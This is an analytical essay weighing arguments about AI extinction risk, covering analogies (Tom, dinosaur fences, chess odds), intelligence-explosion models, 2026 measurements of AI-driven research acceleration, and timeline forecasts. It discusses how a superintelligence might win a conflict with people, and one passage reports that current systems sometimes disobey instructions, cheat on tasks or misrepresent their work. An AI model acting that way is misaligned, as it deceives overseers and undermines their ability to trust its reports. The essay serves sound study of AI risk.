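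So the Tom example supports a moral claim, that people who think their work might kill others shouldn't continue without first showing that it is safe. It isn't evidence for premise 3 or premise 4. The moral claim is reasonable, but the police can find out whether Tom has explosives by searching his apartment that day, while no search of an AI company can show what a system it hasn't built yet will do. Arresting Tom also ends the danger, whereas closing one company leaves its rivals at work.

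The essay mentions that scientists have wrongly predicted before that a new technology would destroy the world, but calls this irrelevant. These failed predictions are irrelevant to whether the police should knock on Tom's door, because knocking takes little effort, but they matter more to someone deciding whether to close down an industry.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* makes a similar comparison with aircraft. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still didn't know how to make it safe.

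The comparison with a flight shows how people treat a 10% risk elsewhere, not that 10% is the right number. Axios notes that inside a lab the figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas an airline's accident rate comes from counting flights. This difference shouldn't reassure anyone, because a passenger who hears "one in ten, though I'm guessing" has no better reason to board than one who hears "one in ten". The guess is easier to change, since a few good experiments could raise or lower it a lot. People who object to the risk from AI also can't opt out of it, as passengers can by not boarding.

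### Fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus

Newport imagines a speaker at a bioethics conference giving a talk on how to fence in a Tyrannosaurus. The other scientists interrupt to ask why the speaker is sure that anyone will soon bring dinosaurs back. If the only answer is that genetics is moving fast, they laugh the speaker out of the room. The dinosaur stands for superintelligence, and the fences for alignment and other means of control. Like the rest of his objection, the comparison is about premise 2, so he could make it even if he agreed that a Tyrannosaurus would be hard to fence in.

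In the comments under Newport's essay, Byrnes replies with a modified version of the dinosaur analogy, in which tens of thousands of experts are spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus. Almost everyone agrees that it is possible and will happen eventually. Some experts expect it in five years, and the sceptics say it will probably take more like fifteen. Many experts, including founders of the field, say that the result could quite possibly be human extinction. Byrnes says that people in that situation should "absolutely 100%" be giving talks on electric fences.

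Both sides can be right about the worlds they describe. They have different thresholds for worrying, but both think the case for building fences depends on the prospects for cloning. They now disagree about a question of fact, namely how likely today's AI research, or whatever replaces it, is to produce superintelligence before people could finish preparing for it.

Most of Byrnes's conditions are true of AI, but they are indirect evidence. No amount of money will clone a Tyrannosaurus if its DNA is gone. The oldest recovered DNA is about two million years old, and the last Tyrannosaurus died about 66 million years ago. If superintelligence faces a similar obstacle, the billions of dollars spent on it don't show that it can be built.

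Newport hasn't identified one, and Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that there is one. Human brains can do things far beyond LLMs, and they run on algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. Anyone who put those algorithms on chips could speed them up and scale them. Byrnes says that this would amount to superintelligence even without recursive self-improvement, the step that Newport calls a sleight of hand. In the analogy, the brain's algorithms correspond to DNA that has survived in every person but that nobody can read.

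That reply shows that superintelligence is possible, but not when it will arrive. Another of Newport's commenters points out that fusion reactors are "always 15 years away". Fusion is a better test of Byrnes's conditions than dinosaurs, because many experts have spent billions on something that works in the Sun and have still missed their predicted dates for decades. People still plan for it. In 2023, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided how it would regulate fusion power plants, before anyone had built one.

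The answer also depends on how long the fences take to build. If they took a week, everyone could wait for the first egg before starting. If alignment needs twenty years of preparation, as Soares suggested it might, waiting until superintelligence is close would be too late.

### Predicting the outcome without the path

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer people who ask for the missing steps by arguing that you can sometimes predict an outcome without them. They distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". They don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive, what technique will produce it or how it would kill people, which are hard calls, but they think the outcome is an easy one. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples. You can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will end up, and that you won't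 win the lottery without knowing which numbers will come up.

The ice cube is predictable because physicists know the law that governs it. Melting ice takes 334 joules per gram, so a 20-gram cube at 0°C needs about 6.7 kilojoules. Water releases 4.2 joules per gram for each degree it cools, so 200 grams of water at 60°C can supply 200 × 4.2 × 60 joules, or about 50 kilojoules, before it reaches 0°C. That is more than enough to melt the cube. A 500-gram block in 50 grams of 60°C water needs 167 kilojoules, but the water can supply less than 13, so most of the block is still frozen when the water reaches 0°C. The same law predicts both results, so physicists can also use it to work out when "the ice will melt" stops being true.

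Their other example is Stockfish, a chess program that will beat you even though you can't predict its moves. There is no law of physics behind this, but there is a long record of games, which chess players summarise in Elo ratings. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, their expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimated his own rating at about 1100 and Stockfish's at 3549, which gives him roughly one chance in 1.3 million. Then he took away Stockfish's queen and lost only one game out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won about half the time. Without a rook, it won nearly every game.

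Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared people fighting a general AI to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster. titotal replies that people might start with the equivalent of several extra queens, since they have the armies and the AI needs people for electricity. He admits that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side, and that he can't say what would count as a queen in a real conflict.

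His result also depended on which program he played. The developers of another engine, Leela, found that their ordinary networks played badly with pieces missing, sometimes as if a lost bishop were still on the board, so they trained new networks for such games. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) puts the engine's strength without a queen at 2000 to 2700 on the website Lichess, depending on the time limit. titotal, whose ratings there were 1200 and 1600, would probably lose to it even with an extra queen, so his games don't show that a queen is enough against other engines. Material still matters, since the developers also offer weaker players games in which Leela starts without its queen and both rooks.

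Chess has fixed rules and millions of recorded games, yet the ratings were little help in predicting games with a piece removed. The analogy also assumes a conflict. Stockfish's programmers built it to beat its opponents, so the analogy can support the claim that a superintelligence would win a fight with people, but not the claim that it would start one.

You can predict an outcome without describing the steps that lead to it when a known law or a long record covers the case. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so there is no record of one. People sometimes point to more capable species displacing less capable ones, or compare training with evolution, but the weaker side didn't design the stronger one in any of those cases. The nearest thing to a law is Bostrom's thesis that most final goals give a system reason to acquire resources, but it doesn't cover which goals training produces.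 Yudkowsky and Soares say that nuclear scientists know the exact neutron multiplication rate at which a reaction runs out of control, while AI developers have only "folk theories" about when an AI will be dangerous. That is a good reason to distrust the developers, but it also means that Yudkowsky and Soares have no such number to support their own prediction.

People who argue that racing to build general AI is dangerous could answer with the analogy of a lottery ticket. A ticket holder can be almost certain of losing without knowing which numbers will come up, because only a few of the millions of possible tickets win. Similarly, they could predict disaster without knowing an AI's goals if only a tiny share of the goals it might end up with would leave people alive. But a lottery company can calculate the odds because it knows how many tickets there are and draws the numbers at random.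 Developers don't draw an AI's goals at random, and nobody knows how large the safe share is.

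## How today's systems might become more capable than people

Newport complains that people who warn about superintelligence never explain how engineers would get there from today's chatbots. Three routes come up most often: developers could keep making LLMs larger and training them better, researchers could invent a different kind of AI, or AI could take over AI research and improve its own successors.

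### Three routes

The first route is to continue what companies already do. Larger networks trained on more text predict better, and for years this scaling made AI systems broadly more capable. More recently, developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The research group Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast over the latest two years it studied as over the previous two. It dates the change to April 2024 and says this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

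Individual models may not need to pass human level. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind paper that 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) describes, starts with 1,000 copies of a human-level AI and multiplies them by ten each year as computing power grows, reaching 100 million after five years. The paper counts that many copies, sharing what they learn and thinking a hundred times faster than people, as a superintelligence. But this argument starts from human-level AI, so it addresses only the last part of the gap that bothers Newport.

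LeCun and Byrnes think LLMs are the wrong design, and they expect the second route, a new kind of system, to matter more. Even if the brain shows that such a system is possible, researchers might not recognise the right design when they see it. The transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, gives large gains when developers train it with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones with little, so a successor could look just as unimpressive in small tests.

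The third route is Good's intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself. In the current version of the idea, AI systems do the work of a company's research staff, writing code, designing experiments and interpreting the results to build the next model, rather than a single program rewriting its own code. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for taking this seriously. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity for a University of Cambridge programme, as Stan (2026) reported in *The window for action may close*.

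Their paper estimates how many researchers a company could run if AI reached expert level. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10^13 tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

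Someone can doubt the first route and still accept the third. LLMs that never become superintelligent might be good enough at AI research to find the design that replaces them. So even if Newport is right that scaling LLMs "won't be nearly enough", to rule out the third route he also has to show that LLMs will stay poor at AI research, or that better AI research won't produce a more capable design. But if LLMs stopped improving tomorrow, the third route would have only today's models to start from, and people would probably have to invent the new design themselves.

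### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a standard equation for innovation, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, for example how much work a system gets out of a given set of chips, and let E be the amount of research effort. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how strongly added effort speeds progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

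While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, better software means more research from the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting that into the equation and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ equals β, software improves at a steady percentage rate. If λ exceeds β by 0.3, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or 1.23, so the next doubling takes 0.81 times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes 6 months. The second then takes 4.9 months, the third 4.0, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into 6 / (1 − 0.812), or about 32 months, and at that point the formula gives an infinite A. If β exceeds λ by 0.3 instead, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and there is no such limit.

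The three cases differ greatly well before anything becomes infinite. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, take 28 months in the accelerating case, five years if λ equals β, and about 15 years in the slowing case.

The best-known estimates of λ/β for AI come from Ho and Whitfill, who compared progress in three subfields of AI research with the number of people publishing in them. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, and any value above 1 means that progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues average these estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months.

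These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for λ/β in the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last rules out a slowdown. The estimates also come from years in which computing power grew rapidly, so some of the progress that the model attributes to researchers may be due to their hardware.

The 1.40 figure for λ looks suspicious for the same reason. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that λ is at most 1 in the standard model, because researchers get in each other's way. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same λ/β would stretch the 17 months to about 23. But most of the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, so the true ratio could be higher.

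Ord shows that the 32-month limit depends on improvements feeding back instantly, so it shouldn't be read as a forecast. He isn't sure that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. In practice, a person or an AI has to develop each improvement and build it into a system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If it never falls below a month, there can be at most 32 rounds of improvement in 32 months, and each adds a finite amount to A.

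Ord thinks growth might still accelerate for a while as machines replace people, then settle at a fast but steady rate when the loop can't get any shorter, and then level off as it nears a ceiling. The ceiling could come from the chips, the type of algorithm or the training data, and it might be well below the limits of intelligence itself. He also points out that if A measures efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in intelligence.

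### Chips, slow experiments and stubborn tasks

The model counts only researchers as an input, but AI research also needs chips to run experiments on, and 20 million AI researchers would compete for them. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it might if small experiments can show what will work in large models. Nobody knows yet which is closer to the truth.

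Better software halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability about every 4.5 months, by one estimate that Chan and colleagues use. But that may not remove the bottleneck. In the analysis behind the pessimistic case, such savings reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion, so experiments still have to keep pace with the training runs.

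Some steps are also slow. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a cleverer researcher still has to wait for the result. Developers could avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, or by finding ways to train the next one faster, but it isn't clear how much either would help.

The third omission is work that AI can't do. Suppose AI does 90% of the steps in a research project instantly, and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed. The project then goes only ten times as fast. At 99%, it goes a hundred times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others finding that an explosion could still happen if automation spread quickly enough in both software and hardware. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

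### Objections to an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on growth assumptions that lack support. He concludes that neither Bostrom's defence nor the philosopher David Chalmers's overcomes the case for scepticism. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. For example, the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

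The reply is that progress need not slow as ideas get harder to find, if the number of researchers grows fast enough. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times. In the model, this makes λ/β about 5, which would have been far more than enough for acceleration if chips had been able to design their own successors. The ratio for researchers alone is lower, because Bloom's team measured effort by spending, which includes laboratories and machines. Thorstad was right that the earlier defences lacked numbers, but the estimates now available are too uncertain either to justify confidence in an explosion or to rule one out.

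The science fiction writer Ted Chiang objected in the New Yorker in 2021 that programs don't improve themselves in this way. His example is a compiler, a program that turns code written by people into instructions for a machine. If a compiler that runs slowly but produces fast programs is used to compile itself, the result is a compiler that does the same job faster. Repeating the process produces the same compiler again, so the improvement happens only once. Chiang thinks civilisations can improve themselves recursively, because many people build on each other's tools, but a single mind probably can't.

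Chiang's compiler stops improving because it applies the same list of tricks each time, but an AI researcher that runs an experiment can learn something its predecessor didn't know. Chan and colleagues describe millions of AI workers building on each other's results, which looks more like Chiang's civilisation than his compiler. Chiang is right that a loop of improvement needs new ideas to keep going. Ord similarly expects agents to stall quickly if they repeatedly redesign the software around them without changing the underlying model.

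François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He pointed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method beats chance on average across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence does not exist, and that intelligence is always specialized, whether for being an octopus or for being human. He also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so nobody can make a "brain in a jar" arbitrarily intelligent.

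Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The theorem covers all possible worlds, including ones where the past tells you nothing about the future, but people don't live in one of those. He illustrates this with a rule for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

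(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as 151/227, or about 67%. The rule doesn't depend on knowing which way the coin is biased, so it would work just as well for a coin biased towards tails. This makes it more general than a method that works only for coins with a 73% chance of heads. A person is more general still, because they can also spot patterns such as alternating heads and tails. Similarly, people are more general than octopuses because they can work out how to do things octopuses can't, such as walk on the Moon.

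Chollet's point about the environment is harder to answer than the theorem. Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself in three days to play Go far better than any person, without studying human games. But the rules of Go fit into a short program, so the computer could always determine which side had won, and nobody can write a program like that to judge how well a hospital is run.

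Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, bases his objection on this difference. He accepts that AI may soon do all AI research, but denies that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed thinks AI gets good at what it can practise. It can practise coding because the internet is full of actual code, but for most jobs the internet only has descriptions of the work. There is "no Github for closing a Series B", meaning no public collection of worked examples of raising money from investors. A lab cut off from the world could raise its test scores for a long time without knowing whether its models were getting better at such jobs. He cites a finding that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders had accepted on a popular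 coding test.

Reed considers three replies. Future AI might learn from far fewer examples, but he says this doesn't help when there are no relevant examples. It might practise in simulations, but nobody in the data centre could check that a simulation was accurate, and some facts, such as what customers will pay for a new product, don't exist until somebody tries to sell it. Or it might learn on the job, as people do, but Reed doubts that a lab could perfect a method for this without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

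The last reply is stronger than Reed allows. People became lawyers and pilots using abilities that evolved long before either job existed, so practice on one set of problems can prepare a learner for very different ones. Developers can already train systems on problems from mathematics, software and science, though only experiments can show whether these are varied enough. AI companies also sell their models to the public, which is how Reed expects the missing data to arrive. If he is right, superintelligence will probably come more slowly and more visibly than it would from a closed lab, but he doesn't claim that it is impossible. His argument also gives little reassurance about skills such as hacking, where a computer can easily check whether an attempt has worked.

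### Measurements from 2026

Newport's 2025 remark about weak coding models quickly went out of date. According to Anthropic's figures in the Cambridge paper, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. Newport may have described the models fairly at the time, but their weakness lasted only about a year and was poor evidence of what LLMs would be able to do.

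But coding is only part of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, from research. The company has also estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 1% of its research and development work in March 2026 and 26% in August. These estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate work done by models.

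Even an accurate figure for the share of work that AI does wouldn't show how much faster AI is improving. Anthropic has said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the gain in staff productivity that it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as about a 40-fold speed-up in researchers' work, but guesses that about fivefold would be enough. The disagreement is about λ. If computing power contributed nothing, the 40-fold figure would imply a λ of about 0.19, and the fivefold figure about 0.43. Both are far below 1.40, and progress would accelerate only if β were lower still.

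To measure the speed of progress, staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate from benchmarks was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from accelerating further over the next year.

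This is the most direct evidence so far that the feedback loop has started, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's evaluators disclose in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The estimate also drops to 1.4 times when they include other developers' models. And a doubling of speed doesn't show that each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Chan and colleagues say productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, although they think newer systems are probably getting close.

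METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on 29 November that recursive self-improvement was a major factor behind his lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes the process as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, so people still do part of the research.

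A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than METR's measurements. Chan and colleagues also quote Google as saying that it uses AI, to different degrees, in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas. But a lab can use AI in almost all its work without progressing much faster.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether AI can choose good experiments, which matters because experiments use up scarce chips. They gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model only described experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote the code and ran it on a single chip. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

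The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, used the chip 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts did, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. A model that was twice as efficient would reach the experts' score in half the computing time, the same gain as from a chip that runs twice as fast. So this kind of skill could partly make up for a shortage of chips. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

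In the same study, the models' performance relative to the experts has doubled steadily every 14.6 months if you ignore computing time and compare only the final scores. So models have recently become much quicker at reaching an expert's result, but their best results aren't improving any faster than before. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, and they didn't ask the models to decide which problems were worth solving.

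The evidence on whether AI systems can carry out whole research projects is mixed. Chan and colleagues describe an early automated system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be looser than for the main programme. But they also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

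Today's systems also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, so people still have to step in. This is a particular problem for the third route, because nobody can rely on unsupervised research from a system that misreports its results. Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the final submissions of the leading models they tested, but they had other AI systems check every experiment plan and report.

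## How soon, and whether the argument needs it to be soon

People who argue about when AI will become dangerous often mix up three claims: that AGI is possible, that it is likely within decades, and that it is likely within a few years. The human brain is good evidence for the first claim, but it isn't evidence that AGI will arrive in any particular decade.

### Which premises need a date

Most of the plain argument doesn't require AGI to arrive soon. Premise 1 is about companies' aims. Premise 4 is about what a superior system could do to people, and it requires only that such a system be possible. Premise 5 depends on when developers expect AGI, since two companies that both expect it in three years will race even if it is thirty years away.

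That leaves premises 2 and 3, which have to be read together. "Soon" in premise 2 means before anyone can reliably choose an AGI's goals and check them. AGI in 2050 would be too soon if that problem takes forty years to solve, but not if it takes five. So "likely within decades" is enough for the argument unless someone can show that alignment can be solved quickly. The claim about the next few years matters more to the choice of remedy, because without it the case for governments halting AI development this year is much harder to make.

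Steven Byrnes's case for planning now requires only a fair chance of superintelligence within twenty years. Because he doesn't expect LLMs to reach superintelligence, his position doesn't depend on the LLM boom continuing, and a chart of how fast LLMs are improving can't confirm or refute it. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, so twenty years is plenty of time to invent a different approach and turn it into a product.

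### What a panel of experts expects

To apply Byrnes's test, you need an estimate of the chance of AGI within twenty years. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects monthly forecasts from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. It repeats some questions to the same people, so it can separate changes of mind from changes in who is answering. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts collected from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

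The panel's demanding definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that more than half the panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and in what year they would agree if they did.

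The median expert gave an 80% chance. Assuming it happens, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so it doesn't mean that experts expect AGI in 2050. Multiplying each figure by 0.8 to account for this gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Drawing a straight line between the first two puts the chance by 2046, twenty years from now, at about one in three. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate answers, but one in three is easily enough to meet Byrnes's condition.

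The definition also makes the dates later than the ones that matter for safety. An AI that did all of a laboratory's research better than its staff wouldn't count as AGI if it were mediocre at legal work, or if the laboratory used it only internally. The same experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter to society at least as much as agriculture did. That is well above the chance they gave AGI by then, so they seem to think AI could transform the world before it meets the definition.

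The wording about agreement adds a further delay. A panellist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument over whether it really is AGI, should answer 2045. The remaining 20% includes doubt about whether AGI is possible, but also the chance that governments ban it, that the panel never agrees, or that AI kills the panellists.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, found that definitions explain much of the disagreement over dates. In one large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of labour. But Sarma and colleagues add that even people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

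### METR's time horizon

Many short forecasts rely on a measurement by METR, the nonprofit that studied the pace of Anthropic's research. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

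P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^k must equal 1/4. If k is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its human testers come to them without background knowledge, like new hires, so an agent with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do any eight-hour job. A 50% horizon describes overall success at a given task length, and the success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks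 that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

When the expert panel began its spring survey, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, while the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours and the public expected 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already above the public's year-end forecast and about twenty minutes below the experts'.

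METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. If a work week is the 50% horizon and k is about 1, the 80% horizon is now about ten hours. In the spring, the median expert didn't expect the 80% horizon to reach eight hours until 2030.

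### Extending the trend, and what could break it

Extrapolating the trend takes one line of arithmetic. If the horizon is H now and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

H × 2^(m/d)

A working year is about 2,000 hours, so going from 40-hour tasks to year-long ones is a fiftyfold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would get there in the summer of 2028. If each takes seven months, as METR estimated before the recent acceleration, they would get there in early 2030. Even an error that large in the doubling time moves the date by less than two years, which is why people who trust the trend tend to expect AGI soon.

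They may be wrong to trust the trend, partly because whatever has been driving it could run out. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of spending on computing power. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold by reassigning chips, but one that already uses half can only double it before having to buy more. Tenfold a year is the same as doubling every 3.6 months, so by November the slowdown hadn't arrived.

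A second reason is that the scale may be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and thirty minutes. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Some of the past growth may have been easier to achieve because models were moving through that range. But he found that the usual assumption is close to right outside it, so this result doesn't by itself predict a slowdown on longer tasks.

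The longest tasks are also the least well measured. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task were recorded as taking twice as long as it really does, the whole trend line would shift but its slope would stay the same. The slope would change if METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

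The biggest doubt is whether the trend applies to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He extends METR's measurements with an index of AI capabilities and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. The central estimates for internal work are about twelve minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, so his figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's.

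When Naam compares the same models, he finds a smaller gap for OpenAI, a factor of 33. If both horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, that gap would amount to a delay of only eighteen months. His more damaging finding is that between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation, so the delay is getting longer. Four months is a short period, though, and he discusses the objection that some of the tasks were impossible, as even a ten-minute job would be if the file the agent needed were on somebody's laptop.

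METR's results agree with Naam's on work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These findings make it unlikely that today's models are close to meeting the panel's definition of AGI. They are weaker evidence against rapid progress in AI research, because much of that work is code that a computer can check.

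### "AI 2027" and its revisions

The best-known forecast that general AI will come soon is "AI 2027", a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with Eli Lifland and others in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario's predictions are dated and numerical, so Kokotajlo and his co-authors could check them against events.

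In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on their numerical measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this figure to 75%. Most of their qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected it to take longer still, before allowing for AI's help with research, because they thought computing power and staff would grow more slowly.

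By then the authors had published a new model with later dates, and newspapers had reported that they were backing away from their forecast. The AI Futures Project complained of "substantial errors" in these articles, one of them in the Guardian, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The forecasts are easy to misread partly because they cover several milestones. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than its whole staff of software engineers. The superhuman AI researcher milestone comes later, when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team in the world without AI. If a reader confuses the two, a date for one can look like a delay or an acceleration.

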